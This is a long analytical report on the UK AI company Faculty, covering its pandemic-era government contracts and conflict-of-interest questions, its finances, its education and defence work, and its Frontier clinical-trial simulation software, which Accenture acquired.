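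### Awards without competition

Faculty had no competitors for the three contracts counted in the NAO's £3 million figure. According to UKAuthority's *Government awards £490m in Covid ICT contracts*, they were direct awards through G-Cloud, a catalogue of technology suppliers whose terms the government has already agreed. A public body can buy from the catalogue without publishing a tender, even outside an emergency, but it must record how it chose the supplier.

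Privacy International instead says that the usual requirement for competition had lapsed for the sake of speed, and Paul describes a competitive round in which only Faculty took part. The contract record is better evidence than either account. It lists the housing award under G-Cloud, so the ministry did not have to suspend any rule to hire Faculty directly. It wanted to do so because it urgently needed analysts.

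Armitage notes that Faculty has always said it won its government work through open and proper procurement. Warner dates the competition for the £930,000 contract to December 2019, while the official notice gives a closing date of 20 November. Both dates are before the pandemic, which makes it hard to argue that Faculty's friends in Downing Street steered emergency money into that contract. The notice does not show how open the competition was, because its category covers both small competitions and direct purchases.

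The contract that followed in April was two and a half times as large and was awarded without competition. Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020) reports that the file contains no documented basis for choosing Faculty, although there was an obvious case for keeping the firm because its people were already working on the data and would have been hard to replace in the middle of a crisis. NHSX officials told the auditors that the health department had made the award and followed due process.

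### Patient data

Privacy campaigners objected that the government had let private companies work on NHS data without telling the public on what terms. In April 2020 the technology and law campaign group Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy demanded the contracts and data-sharing agreements for the Datastore. "We don't know what they're permitted to do with [the data]," Foxglove's director, Cori Crider, told reporters. The government published the contracts in June, hours before the two organisations were due to start legal proceedings.

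The contracts partly justified their suspicion. openDemocracy reported that the original terms gave Faculty and Palantir intellectual property rights that would have let them train their technology on the work and profit from their access to NHS data. A company can benefit in this way without keeping any patient records, because it can keep the improved software. Government lawyers said that a later amendment to Faculty's contract had resolved the problem, but gave no details.

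Faculty replied that the data was anonymous and that the project gave it no access to any health data. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Warner's evidence to the inquiry that for a few weeks Faculty understood NHS data in more detail than almost anyone in the country, unless "health data" means the records of identifiable patients. The hospital forecasts could work from daily counts of admissions at a trust, which identify nobody. The chest scans were more sensitive. The NHS had pseudonymised them, replacing names with codes that somebody holding the key could reverse.

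The housing ministry's contract raised a separate concern about privacy. It allowed for the analysis of credit scores, social media posts and utility bills, which could show where households were getting into difficulty but can also reveal a great deal about individuals. The ministry said that Faculty was helping it monitor the effects of COVID-19 on local communities, and that the blacked-out passages in the published contract concerned sensitive data it held.

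### The Warner brothers at SAGE and in Downing Street

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brought together the scientists who advised ministers on the pandemic. Ben Warner attended for Downing Street, and *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020) and *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) list him as an observer on 10 and 13 March respectively. Marc Warner attended the 18 March meeting, which advised closing schools nationally. Critics objected that this gave a private company a chance to influence government policy. Marc Warner replied that the NHS, his client, had asked him to go, and that he would attend whatever meetings it found useful.

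The meeting's subject supports his account. The group discussed a new NHSX data hub, due within days, and few people knew more about the data than Warner. However, the attendance list gives his affiliation as NHSX and does not show that he ran a company with an NHSX contract.

Warner's evidence to the inquiry describes closer contact than the critics knew about in 2020. He thinks he may have attended a Cabinet meeting, and he went to two small meetings with the prime minister, Boris Johnson. At the second, on 14 March, Cummings and Ben Warner briefed Johnson on the danger to the NHS of a "herd immunity" strategy, which lets the virus spread until enough people are immune to stop it. The reply about the client's wishes is weaker here, because although the NHS had asked Warner to be in Downing Street, Cummings, who had hired Faculty for Vote Leave, asked him into the room.

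Warner took no notes at those two meetings and received no agenda or minutes. He no longer has his WhatsApp messages from the time, which he says he deleted in line with his clients' rules on information. According to the SAGE minutes, their lists of observers may be incomplete. Most of what is known about his access therefore depends on his memory.

Warner says he told officials informally about his brother as soon as he started work, and formally on 1 April 2020, the day the £2.3 million contract began. He adds that civil service policy did not class the relationship as a conflict of interest. Faculty had no obvious financial reason to prefer one pandemic strategy to another, since the NHS would have needed forecasts under any of them. It was more likely to gain by learning early what the government needed. Warner says the need to gather requirements for the data dashboards was greatest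 in those two weeks of March, when he was often in Downing Street and the Cabinet Office. Gathering requirements is normal work for a contractor, but it gives the contractor an advantage over competitors for later contracts.

### Lord Agnew and the data ethics centre

Lord Agnew, a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, owned £90,000 of Faculty shares when the company won the April contract. He oversaw the Government Digital Service, which promotes technology in public services, and had responsibilities for pandemic procurement across government. The government said he had declared the shares in the House of Lords register.

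A better defence is that Agnew had no formal part in the purchases. Direct awards through G-Cloud did not need review by either of his departments, so the auditors reasoned that he "would not be involved", as quoted by UKAuthority. Agnew was an education minister in 2019, when the Government Digital Service helped with the review of AI in government that The New European had connected with his shares. He moved to the Cabinet Office only in February 2020.

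Agnew also had little money at stake. If the £90,000 value of his shares was based on the £80 million at which investors reportedly valued Faculty in 2019, he owned about 0.1% of the company. If a £2.3 million contract had raised Faculty's value by ten times as much, £23 million, his shares would have gained about £26,000.

Digital Health reports that Agnew relinquished the shares on 23 August 2020. Armitage notes that he put them into a blind trust. The trustees of a blind trust manage the shares without consulting the owner, who remains entitled to the returns, so Agnew could still profit if Faculty did well.

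The Guardian reported in July 2020 that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body on the use of data and AI, had hired Faculty while one of the company's executives sat on the centre's board. Faculty replied that the executive had recused himself from the decision. Recusal is the usual remedy, but it still relies on colleagues to judge a board member's company as they would any other.

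### What the auditors examined

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, published on 18 November 2020, covers more than 8,600 contracts, worth £18 billion, that departments and their agencies had awarded by 31 July. The NAO looked closely at 20 with apparent risks, often chosen after complaints in the press or in letters. In the cases with potential ministerial conflicts of interest, it found that the ministers had properly declared their interests, and it found "no evidence of their involvement in procurement decisions or contract management".

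The auditors were much less satisfied with the paperwork. A note to the National Audit Office's press release on the report, *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, lists three contracts with Faculty. For two of them, the awarding bodies had not documented any consideration of conflicts of interest. According to Digital Health, only NHSX had considered them, and it concluded that there were no potential conflicts. That conclusion is surprising, because a minister owned shares in Faculty and the chief executive's brother worked in Downing Street. NHSX could reasonably have decided that neither fact affected the award, but both were still potential conflicts.

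The poor records also weaken the finding of "no evidence", since auditors depend heavily on files. The G-Cloud rules provide a separate reason to accept the finding about Agnew. The rules do not resolve the questions about Cummings and Ben Warner, and the finding does not cover them because they were advisers, not ministers. The three contracts also did not include the £930,000 award, the 2019 review or the work for the data ethics centre. The auditors did not assess value for money, so their report does not show whether Faculty's systems were worth what the government paid.

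Julia Lopez, a Cabinet Office minister, defended the government's pandemic buying by citing the extreme urgency of getting supplies to front-line workers. Urgency is a better reason for choosing a supplier quickly than for leaving a contract unpublished for months. Guidance recommended publication within 90 days, but the government had published only a quarter of its larger pandemic contracts in that time. The notice for Faculty's £930,000 contract, signed in February, appeared on 25 November, a week after the auditors reported.

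## 2021 to 2025: new investors, schools and defence

Six months after the auditors' report, Faculty raised £30 million from the Apax Digital Fund, which the private equity firm Apax runs to invest in technology companies. Faculty (2021) announced the investment on 24 May and said it had now raised nearly £40 million since its founding. According to Apax (2026), the firm met Faculty in 2017 and became a client before it invested. Mark Beith, a partner at the fund, joined Faculty's board.

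### What the money was for

Faculty called its plan "AI as a Service". It would build a system for a client and provide training and support for as long as the client used it. Like Accenture's managed services, this would bring steadier income than one-off projects.

The money was also meant to pay for a staff training programme, expansion abroad and more than 400 new jobs in engineering, product and delivery. Faculty had only a little over 400 employees in total when Accenture agreed to buy it, so it seems to have missed the jobs target, unless it was counting replacements for people who left.

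In 2021 Faculty said it had worked with more than 230 customers, 52 of them new in the previous financial year, including the National Crime Agency, Red Bull and Moonpig. By October 2024 it put the number at more than 300. If both figures are right, it added about 70 customers in more than three years, so most of its growth probably came from larger projects. It still gave the total it had raised as "over £40m", so it had raised hardly any more money.

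### Revenue, losses and staff

Faculty files its accounts at Companies House, the British company register, under its legal name, Faculty Science Limited. Endole's *Faculty Science Limited*, a summary of those accounts, gives revenue of £41.7 million for the year to March 2025, up 29%. BusinessCloud (2026) reports a pre-tax loss of £3.8 million for the same year. The loss for the previous year comes from a Guardian article reproduced by Rainbow Radio as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025). It is unclear from the article whether that loss is before tax. The other figures for that year are calculated from the changes that Endole lists.

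| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £32.4 million | £41.7 million |
| Loss | £4.4 million | £3.8 million |
| Employees | 306 | 372 |
| Cash at year end | £17.0 million | £12.0 million |
| Net assets at year end | £21.7 million | £18.0 million |

Faculty was growing quickly, but mostly by hiring. Its staff grew by 22%, while its revenue per employee grew by only about 6%, to £112,000. That is well above Accenture's $91,000 but still typical of a business that sells people's time.

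The losses were manageable. Faculty's cash fell by £5.1 million in the year to March 2025, and at that rate the remaining £12 million would have lasted until the middle of 2027. Before then the company would have had to make a profit, raise more money or find a buyer.

When the sale was announced, Beith said Faculty had quadrupled its revenue in four years. If he was counting back from March 2025, revenue in the year to March 2021 was about £10.4 million. That figure is hard to reconcile with Warner's statement in October 2020 that private companies provided about 80% of the business. Faculty's pandemic awards between February and June 2020 came to about £4 million, which would be nearly 40% of £10.4 million if Faculty earned it all that year. Warner may have been counting clients or describing a longer period, or Beith may have been measuring from a different year.

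The public share in later years is also uncertain. The Guardian found government contracts worth at least £26.6 million and set them beside a single year's sales of £32 million, but Faculty had won those contracts over several years. Consolidate's *Faculty Science Limited*, an entry in a database of political donations and public contracts, lists eight awards worth £15.6 million in 2024. That equals 37% of revenue for the year to March 2025. It is only a rough guide, because some of the contracts ran for longer than a year and official notices often give a maximum value. (The database's totals for 2020 and 2022 are far too large to be Faculty's income, and probably include the ceilings of agreements that many suppliers share.)

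### From a marking tool to the Content Store

One of Faculty's larger contract awards of 2024 came from the Department for Education, which had first hired it for AI work a year earlier. *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2023), the department's order form for that first job, set a price of £349,699 and mentioned "significant ministerial and prime ministerial interest". Faculty had to agree 20 possible uses of generative AI in education with the department and test them at hackathons, short events where teams build and try out software. It then had to train a model for tasks that existing tools could not do. The work was scheduled to run from late September 2023 to the end of January 2024.

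The project produced a trial tool that marked pupils' work, gave personalised feedback and set revision exercises, as UKAuthority's *DfE research highlights potential for GenAI in education* describes. The department also concluded that standard language models did not follow England's national standards closely enough for use in schools. A model trained on general internet text may produce correct material on fractions that doesn't match what nine-year-olds in England are supposed to learn.

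The department responded with the AI Education Content Store, a library of official teaching material in a form that software can easily use. Contracts Finder (2024) records that the department chose Faculty on 9 August 2024 and agreed to pay £3 million for a year's work from 2 September. The store was intended for companies that make software for schools, and teachers would benefit through better products. Faculty (2024) said that the store would hold programmes of study, lesson plans and anonymised pupil assessments. The company led the work with three education organisations and hired a specialist law firm to set rules for protecting pupils' data.

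The contract's price later doubled to £6 million under a notice dated 9 January 2026, three days after Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. The notice, the Department for Education's *Content Store Contract* (2026), lists the previous value as £4.5 million, but that was probably the original ceiling, since the first notice gave a range up to that amount. It also gives an end date of 1 September 2026. The department attributed the increase to "new high priority strategic requirements" that it could not have foreseen, but did not say what they were. Both notices class Faculty as a small or medium-sized enterprise, which normally means fewer than 250 employees, although Faculty had passed 300 before it won the contract.

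### How the store works

The store splits documents into passages of about 500 tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process), or roughly 375 English words. Software can search the passages by meaning as well as by keyword, according to the Department for Education's technical guide, *AIECS Public Serving API* (2026).

For example, a teacher might ask a lesson-planning tool for a Year 4 exercise on equivalent fractions. The tool searches the store for the relevant passages of the curriculum and passes them to a language model with the request. The model can then work from the official text instead of having to rely on its training data, some of which may come from American schools. Companies can also download whole datasets to train or test their own models.

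Faculty tested early versions of the store at hackathons in January, March and June 2025, first with software companies and later also with teachers. *Transforming learning through AI* (O'Garro-Priddie and Alom, 2025) acknowledges that some users in March struggled to find anything because the search covered only file names, not contents. The public version, which opened on 17 February 2026, searches the text itself.

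The store's contents are more modest than the first announcement suggested. The Department for Education's *Licensing* page credits the department, the schools inspectorate Ofsted, the agency that sets primary school tests, the Education Endowment Foundation and Oak National Academy, which publishes free lessons, but no exam board. A procurement document on Contracts Finder had warned companies not to count on exam boards' material and described the amount of pupil work as limited. A determined developer could therefore have collected much of the material without the store, but the store saves small companies from each having to find, clean and cut up the documents themselves.

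### What the store has achieved

The contract has produced a working public service, which the Home Office could not say of its propaganda detector a year after launch. There is still little evidence of the service's use. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2025) says that 16 innovators received funding to build tools with the store's material, mainly to reduce teachers' workload. In 2026 the department chose five organisations for six months of extra technical help, partly to learn how the store could best support such companies.

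According to the same procurement document, the earlier marking project showed how material in this form can improve AI models' performance on educational tasks. This is a good reason to build the store, but it concerns the quality of a model's answers. Whether teachers save time or pupils learn more depends on the products companies make and whether schools use them.

The Department for Education has also been cautious about letting AI talk to children. Its support programme excludes AI tutors and chatbots for pupils (*Advanced Support Programme*, 2026). Yet the government has offered developers access to the store in its announcement *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. A company can therefore use the material to build a tutor, but it can't get the programme's extra help.

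### Into defence

Faculty began debating in 2019 whether to work for the armed forces. The year before, Google employees had protested, and some resigned, over a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2021 Faculty hired Andrew van der Lem, a former senior civil servant, to "dip a toe in the water", as he put it in *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (Coulter, 2025). By March 2025 his team had about 70 people, roughly a sixth of the 400 employees the article mentions, although Coulter calls it more than a fifth of the staff.

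In its first defence work, Faculty tested AI on six projects with the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, part of the Ministry of Defence. In one, it worked out how often satellites needed to send information to Earth, which greatly reduced the bandwidth they used. Van der Lem said that much defence work involves small AI systems that run on the equipment itself, since a device in the field can't depend on a connection to a distant data centre. He also saw a use for large language models in planning. An officer might ask how local farmers would react to a tank crossing their fields, or what would happen if troops blockaded a bridge. A model can suggest possibilities that a tired officer has missed, but it could also mislead the officer with a fluent answer about farmers it has no information about.

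Faculty let employees refuse defence projects. Van der Lem estimated that "dozens" did so, and said that nobody had left or threatened to leave over the work. He also said that Faculty worked only with countries allied with the UK.

### Drones and weapons

The Guardian article that reported Faculty's 2024 loss, *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025), was mainly about drones. It quoted a statement by Faculty's defence partner Hadean, a British start-up, that Faculty had experience of "developing and deploying AI models on to UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles). Hadean said in a press release that the two companies were working on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and "exploring autonomous swarming", in which many drones coordinate with little human control.

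The Guardian understood that the work with Hadean did not include weapons targeting. Faculty would not say whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements. It said it helped defence partners create "safer, more robust solutions", had rigorous ethical policies and followed the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI.

Defence contractors often can't discuss their projects, so the refusal to answer is not evidence that Faculty worked on weapons. But the exclusion of targeting from one partnership gives only limited assurance. Software that recognises a person and follows them across a field can help a rescue team, a surveillance unit or a missile operator. Whether it becomes part of a weapon depends on what the customer connects it to, which Faculty may not control after delivery. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to seek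 an international agreement on how the laws of war apply to lethal drones.

### Defence supplier and safety tester

Critics in the same article were at least as concerned about Faculty's combined roles. Besides its defence work and many government contracts, the company tested models for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that examines advanced AI. Natalie Bennett, a Green Party peer, said this went beyond a poacher turning gamekeeper, because Faculty was "doing both roles at the same time". Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, asked how Faculty kept its advice to the institute independent and avoided using what it learned there in its other business.

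The government had already said that Faculty, in its work for the institute, was "not conflicted through the development of their own model". This is an advantage, because a company that builds large models would be testing either its own products or its competitors'. But Faculty also resold other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, so it had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a developer whose products the institute might examine. The government did not address that interest in its answer, or Sanchez-Graells's question about inside knowledge.

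The defence work creates a weaker conflict of interest. A company that sells AI to the military could benefit if official advice on AI risks were lenient on military uses. However, the institute's November 2024 contract with Faculty was for a study of how people use language models for crime and other harmful purposes, which has little to do with drones. Nobody in the article gave an example of defence interests affecting a safety test.

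Van der Lem dismissed the criticism. He told Coulter that "lots of people got in touch and treated it as an advert" because they liked to see a British company helping to protect Britain. His reply answers objections to defence work itself, but not the questions about independence.

### Adviser and donor

Warner had also been a member of the government's AI Council, which BusinessCloud describes as an independent expert committee that advised ministers and leaders of the AI industry. He was therefore helping to advise a government that was also his client. The council did not award contracts, and it would have lacked practical experience without anyone from an AI company. But general advice to use more AI benefits every company that sells it, so recusal, which the data ethics centre relied on for a single contract, does not work for a national strategy.

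Faculty also had a link with the Labour Party. Consolidate lists a non-cash donation worth £36,000 on 28 June 2024, six days before the general election that brought Labour to power. Such donations are usually goods, services or staff time. If Faculty gave staff time, the donation would seem to conflict with its statement that it had stopped political work in 2019. The donation came between the 8 May closing date for the Content Store contract and the award in August under the new government. The timing alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because Faculty had already run the research project behind the store and would have been a strong candidate whichever party won.

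## Frontier, Faculty's decision software, from its origins to Accenture's product range

Faculty launched Frontier on 18 May 2022, when it had about 250 staff. Marc Warner wrote in Faculty's launch post, *A new frontier for decision-making* (2022), that the company had spent two years turning lessons from client projects into a product. Work on it therefore began at about the time of the hospital forecasts. Warner presented Frontier as a layer on top of a business's existing systems, such as the software that records its orders and stock.

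Frontier was meant to solve a common problem in large organisations, where each team makes the choice that suits it best and the organisation as a whole does badly. For example, a factory manager can cut the cost of each item with long production runs, but fill a warehouse with goods that nobody has ordered. Ilya Feige, then Faculty's director of AI, argued in *Computational twins; the key to merging operational and strategic planning* (2022) that a company needs a model of the whole process to see such effects.

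### Why a forecast is not enough

When a clinical trial is forecast to finish four months late, the planner might open more hospital sites, replace the slow ones or admit a wider range of patients. Choosing between these actions requires an estimate of what each would change, which the forecast doesn't provide.

Past data can give the wrong answer to that question even when they give good forecasts. Suppose a drug company's records show that trials with more sites tend to finish later. The reason may be that planners open extra sites to help when recruitment is already going badly. A model that learned this pattern can correctly forecast that a trial with many sites will be late, but a planner who used it to decide whether to open more would wrongly conclude that extra sites cause the delay.

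Statisticians who study causation write the two quantities differently. P(late | many sites) is the chance that a trial is late given that it has many sites. P(late | do(many sites)) is the chance that it would be late if somebody decided to give it many sites. Ordinary machine learning estimates the first, but estimating the second requires an experiment, a fair comparison between similar trials, or prior knowledge of how recruitment works.

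Faculty relies heavily on prior knowledge. Robert Hardwick (2026), who helped design and write Frontier's simulation engine, explains why in *Agents are automating the ‘white box’ world of decision-making*, using the example of a drug that nobody has yet tested in humans. The drug has no trial history, and records of similar trials may have missing or wrong entries. But the planner knows that a regulator will not approve a trial faster than its minimum review period, and that a site can't enrol patients before it opens. A programmer can write such facts into a simulation without any data.

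Hardwick calls this a "white box" because a user can find out why the simulation produced its result. If it predicts 14 months of recruitment, the user may find that one slow regulator accounts for 11 of them. A purely predictive model might give only the total. He accepts that such "black box" models are often better where data are plentiful and mistakes are cheap to detect, as with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Checking a predicted shape costs a laboratory much less than rerunning a trial costs a drug company.

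However, the explanation is only as accurate as the rule behind it. If the slow regulator has recently hired more reviewers, the simulation will produce a wrong number and a clear but incorrect explanation for it. An expert can at least spot the mistake, which is harder in a model with millions of learned parameters.

### From data to a recommended decision

Building a Frontier system starts with the client's data. Faculty's *Frontier*, an overview of the product, lists connections to common data and cloud services, including Snowflake, Databricks and AWS, so the client does not have to replace them. According to Faculty's *Modelling Business Reality*, the software represents a business process as elements that move through stages, and records each move as an event. In a clinical trial, an element might be a hospital that signs a contract, opens as a site and enrols its first patient. In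 the version for running public services, which Faculty sells through the UK government's supplier catalogue, the elements are the people who use the service.

Data scientists then fit predictive models to the steps. One model might estimate how long a Spanish hospital takes to sign its contract, and another how many patients it will recruit each month. If the client already has some of these models, Frontier can use them.

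The computational twin combines the models and the client's business rules into a simulation of the whole process. It calculates totals from the individual elements, so the recruitment figure for Spain is the sum of the figures for Spanish hospitals. This matters when several departments plan from the same trial, because if the supply team expects 200 patients and the finance team expects 150, either the first will order the wrong amount of medicine or the second will budget the wrong amount of money.

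To simulate a choice, the software moves the elements through the stages under the chosen assumptions. Faculty's *Real-World Decision Testing* describes forecasts with confidence intervals. Such intervals usually come from running a simulation many times with different random outcomes and counting how often each result appears. Users can also replay past events to check whether the twin would have reproduced what happened.

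The last step is a search for the best choice. Faculty has not published its algorithms, but a textbook version of the problem would be to choose the plan *x* that minimises the cost *C*(*x*), subject to

P(*T*(*x*) ≤ deadline) ≥ 80%,

where *T*(*x*) is the time the plan takes. The 80% is the manager's decision. A manager who can't tolerate a late trial will set it higher and pay more.

Faculty's *What is a computational twin?* (2023) dates similar models to the 1960s and attributes their improvement to machine learning, which can learn rules too complicated to write by hand. The article distinguishes a computational twin from a digital twin, which usually copies an object or physical system, such as a jet engine or the airflow in a building. The distinction is not strict, because Faculty's own examples of digital twins include overseeing a manufacturing process.

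More recently, Frontier has gained AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps for the user. Faculty (2025) announced Frontier 3 in October 2025 with an agent called ADA, which answers questions in ordinary language. By September 2026, Hardwick was describing agents that set up different trial designs and run the simulations. An agent can try far more designs than a planning team, but its simulations all rest on the same assumptions, so they are not independent evidence.

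### An illustration with 120 patients

The following example uses invented figures. A drug company needs 120 patients and is comparing two plans. Plan A uses a few productive sites, and Plan B uses many smaller, cheaper ones. If every site worked, each plan would recruit 20 patients a month and take six months, so Plan B looks better because it costs $100,000 less.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
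| Sites | 10 | 20 |
| Patients per working site per month | 2 | 1 |
| Cost | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Time if every site recruits | 6 months | 6 months |
| Sites that recruit nobody | 10% | 30% |
| Patients per month from the rest | 18 | 14 |
| Time to reach 120 patients | 6.7 months | 8.6 months |
| Chance of finishing within 7.5 months | 93% | 24% |

pharmaphorum's *Beyond AI hype* reports that 11% of vetted sites never enrol a patient. In the example, such sites delay Plan A by about three weeks and Plan B by about two and a half months. With these delays, Plan A finishes 1.9 months earlier than Plan B and costs $100,000 more, so it is the better choice if each month saved is worth more than about $52,500 to the company.

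The last row of the table accounts for chance by treating each site as failing independently, with a probability of 10% in Plan A and 30% in Plan B. Either plan needs at least 16 patients a month to finish within seven and a half months. Plan A reaches that rate if no more than two of its ten sites fail, which is likely. Plan B reaches it only if no more than four of its 20 sites fail, but on average six would.

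A search can also find plans that nobody proposed. If the company can mix Plan A's $50,000 sites with Plan B's $20,000 sites, eight of the first and four of the second would cost $480,000 and have about an 82% chance of finishing within seven and a half months. No cheaper mix reaches 80%. A spreadsheet could solve a problem this small, but a real trial might have hundreds of possible sites in dozens of countries, each with its own opening date and approval rules.

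The recommendation depends almost entirely on the 30% failure rate for small sites. If both kinds of site fail 11% of the time, both plans take about 6.7 months and Plan B is better because it is cheaper. The company's records might show the 30% rate only because earlier planners opened small sites late, in countries where recruitment was already difficult. If so, small sites that opened on time might do much better, and the simulation's output would not reveal the mistake.

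### Novartis

Novartis, the Swiss drug company, is the customer that Faculty and Accenture mention most often. Its head of development, Shreeram Aradhye, compares running a trial to navigating a ship across an ocean rather than launching a rocket. In Faculty's case study *Lesson 08 Novartis*, he describes several AI tools that Novartis already used. One, Protocol AI, shows trial designers how comparable trials were set up and how they performed. Others help choose sites and write first drafts of reports.

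Frontier was meant to connect these tools. The case study describes a computational twin of the trial process that Novartis could use to test ways of linking its AI projects and to find out which decisions would benefit most from further investment. It would eventually link decisions about individual patients and sites to decisions about the whole portfolio of trials. Much of this was still planned, and the case study describes the largest benefits as yet to come.

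Neither company has published a measured result for Frontier at Novartis. The case study reports that trials designed with AI were more likely to finish ahead of schedule, but it gives no numbers and refers to Novartis's AI tools in general. It also does not include how Novartis chose those trials. If managers tried the tools first on simpler trials, those would have finished sooner anyway.

The numbers are firmer for one trial. According to Aaj TV's *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions*, Aradhye said that AI helped Novartis choose sites in 2023 for a 14,000-person trial of Leqvio, its cholesterol drug. Choosing sites took a two-hour meeting instead of the usual four to six weeks, and the trial closed only 13 patients above its target. Aradhye credited AI in general, so these numbers do not isolate Frontier's effect either. Novartis also had long experience of its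 own to draw on. Timmerman Report describes the company's effort to turn decades of trial records into a digital picture of its operations.

Novartis' *Smarter decisions at scale* (July 2026) is the best evidence that the company values the method. It says that "trial computational twins" can help predict how a trial's design will affect the way it runs, and let planners test alternatives quickly. It does not name Faculty, but it uses Faculty's term. It also quotes Aradhye's aim of making each step valuable on its own and "collectively transformative", which is nearly the title of Faculty's case study. The page gives no figure for time or money saved.

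Faculty's *Decision Intelligence for Clinical Trials*, a sales page for Frontier, carries a testimonial from Aradhye about spending a year looking at how AI could help with trials. The testimonial joins two remarks from the case study, neither of which mentions Frontier.

### Claims of speed and accuracy

The sales page also claims that Frontier cuts trial planning "from 10 weeks to ~10 minutes", but does not name the client or explain how Faculty measured this. *The Execution Gap*, an industry report by Metherell that draws on interviews with Faculty's staff and others, gives the earlier time as ten days. Both figures may be right if the ten weeks cover a full round of planning and the ten days only the preparation of scenarios. Ten minutes is probably the time the software needs to produce the options, and doctors, statisticians and finance managers still have to agree on one.

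Metherell also reports a 21% improvement in forecasting in one deployment, again without naming the client. The figure is hard to interpret without the starting point. It could mean that errors fell by 21%, or that a forecast that used to be right 60% of the time is now right about 73%.

Faculty made the boldest and earliest claim about Frontier in a 2023 article, promising scenario planning with "predictive accuracy of around 98%" without giving a test or definition to support the figure. Such accuracy would be difficult to establish for any product, because a company carries out only one of the plans it simulates. It can compare that plan's forecast with the result, but it can't check the forecasts for the others. Testing the software on past events has the same limitation, since the records contain only the decisions that managers made.

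Customers outside the drug industry have praised Frontier but given few numbers. Huw Thomas, finance director of the Hywel Dda health board in Wales, called it "a very powerful platform" that lets the board rewind and fast-forward through its operations. Faculty also offers Frontier to hospitals for planning elective care (treatment that can be scheduled in advance).

Drug companies can also build something similar themselves. Gilead Sciences, an American drug company, based its version on the Poisson-Gamma model, a standard statistical method that starts with an expected recruitment rate for a site and revises it as recruitment proceeds. In the textbook version, the revised rate is (α + *n*) / (β + *t*), where α/β is the initial expected rate and *n* is the number of patients recruited in *t* months. With α = 2 and β = 1, a planner expects two patients a month. If the site has recruited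 nobody after three months, the estimate falls to 2/4, or one patient every two months.

According to Metherell, Gilead's forecasts for two late-stage trials had taken about six months of discussion between departments. Staff can now query the model through AI agents, and they review its assumptions before it runs. Yi Hong, who leads the work, says the agents matter less than the data, the tested model and the understanding of the process that Gilead already had. Gilead is a useful comparison for Frontier because a large drug company may have all three, and Metherell cites a Tufts University survey in which large companies were especially likely to build their AI tools in-house.

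### From Accenture's partner to Accenture's product

On 5 December 2023, Faculty (2023) announced that Accenture would become the "preferred implementation partner" for Frontier, which Faculty then called an AI operating system. In such an arrangement, one company supplies the software, and the other's consultants install it and adapt the client's work to it. The partnership gave Faculty access to a much larger sales force and gave Accenture more than two years to see how Frontier worked in practice before it bought Faculty. The companies did not publish how many clients the partnership brought in.

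Accenture added Frontier to its product range when the sale closed in March 2026. In June, Faculty was still selling "Faculty Frontier" under its own brand when it released the Life Sciences Developer Studio, a set of tools that customers and partners can use to build and test computational twins of clinical trials (Faculty, 2026). Co-founder Andy Brookes spoke for the product as Faculty's chief technology officer.

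One drawback of keeping the name is that OpenAI also has a product called Frontier, a platform for AI agents. According to Fortune's *Accenture* news page, OpenAI enlisted Accenture and three other consultancies in February 2026 to promote it. Accenture therefore works with two unrelated products called Frontier, both involving AI agents.

There is less sign of new customers. Accenture's March announcement names only Novartis, which was already a client. Faculty's June release refers to "leading pharma organisations", and Hardwick mentioned some of the world's largest drug companies in September, but neither gives a name. The product's focus also seems to have narrowed. Faculty launched Frontier for businesses in general, with supply chains as a leading example, and promised in October 2025 to follow its first agent, for clinical trials, with others for supply chains, operations and finance.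 The main Frontier release since the sale was again for clinical trials. This may be sensible, since drug companies make expensive decisions and can afford to pay for help with them.

Frontier's connection with Accenture's other software is also unclear. Frontier could complement AI Refinery, Accenture's existing platform for building and running AI agents. For example, an agent could run a Frontier simulation before recommending a change to a trial. Neither the March announcement nor the June release mentions such a link. Accenture's promise to connect "data, AI models and business processes" describes what Frontier already did before the sale.

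### Frontier and Palantir

Bloomberg called Faculty a rival to Palantir when the sale was announced, but the two companies' main products take different approaches. Palantir's Foundry platform organises a client's data into what the company calls an ontology, a shared map of the things the client deals with and how they are linked. In a clinical trial, these might be hospitals, patients and shipments of medicine. Staff can see that a shipment is late, find the hospitals that need it and send a replacement, all in one system. Foundry is therefore strongest at giving people and software a shared view of the present that they can act on.

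Frontier centres on a simulated process. It uses data on the company's current state mainly as a starting point for working out what would happen if the company opened four more sites or dropped a country. It differs from Foundry only in emphasis, since Foundry users can also attach predictive models and test scenarios, and Frontier can also run on live data.

Faculty also lists Palantir among the platforms that Frontier connects to, so a client could keep its data in Foundry and run its simulations in Frontier. Faculty's comparison chart covers Frontier, dashboards and ordinary data-science models, but not Palantir. The two firms are more clearly rivals when they compete for a contract or a share of a client's budget.

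### How much of it is a product

Frontier depends on good data, which many clients lack. In the Tufts survey of 302 people in the drug industry, 41% named data quality as an obstacle to using AI, and only about one in five were very confident that their tools' training data were accurate and clean. Hardwick suggests filling the gaps with expert knowledge, which works well for fixed facts such as a regulator's minimum review period. It is riskier for judgements such as how fast a new site will recruit, because experts can be wrong, and the rare decisions with the least data also have the least history to check their estimates against.

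People have to fill those gaps and do most of the work of setting Frontier up. Feige described the models as "custom built" in 2022, and Faculty wrote in its 2023 article that a computational twin was "not an 'off-the-shelf' product". Faculty's *Decision-making powered by AI* describes a simulation configured to each client's process and targets. Somebody has to find out how the client really makes its decisions, choose which one to improve, collect the rules and persuade managers to trust the result. Accenture's consultants already do much the same work.

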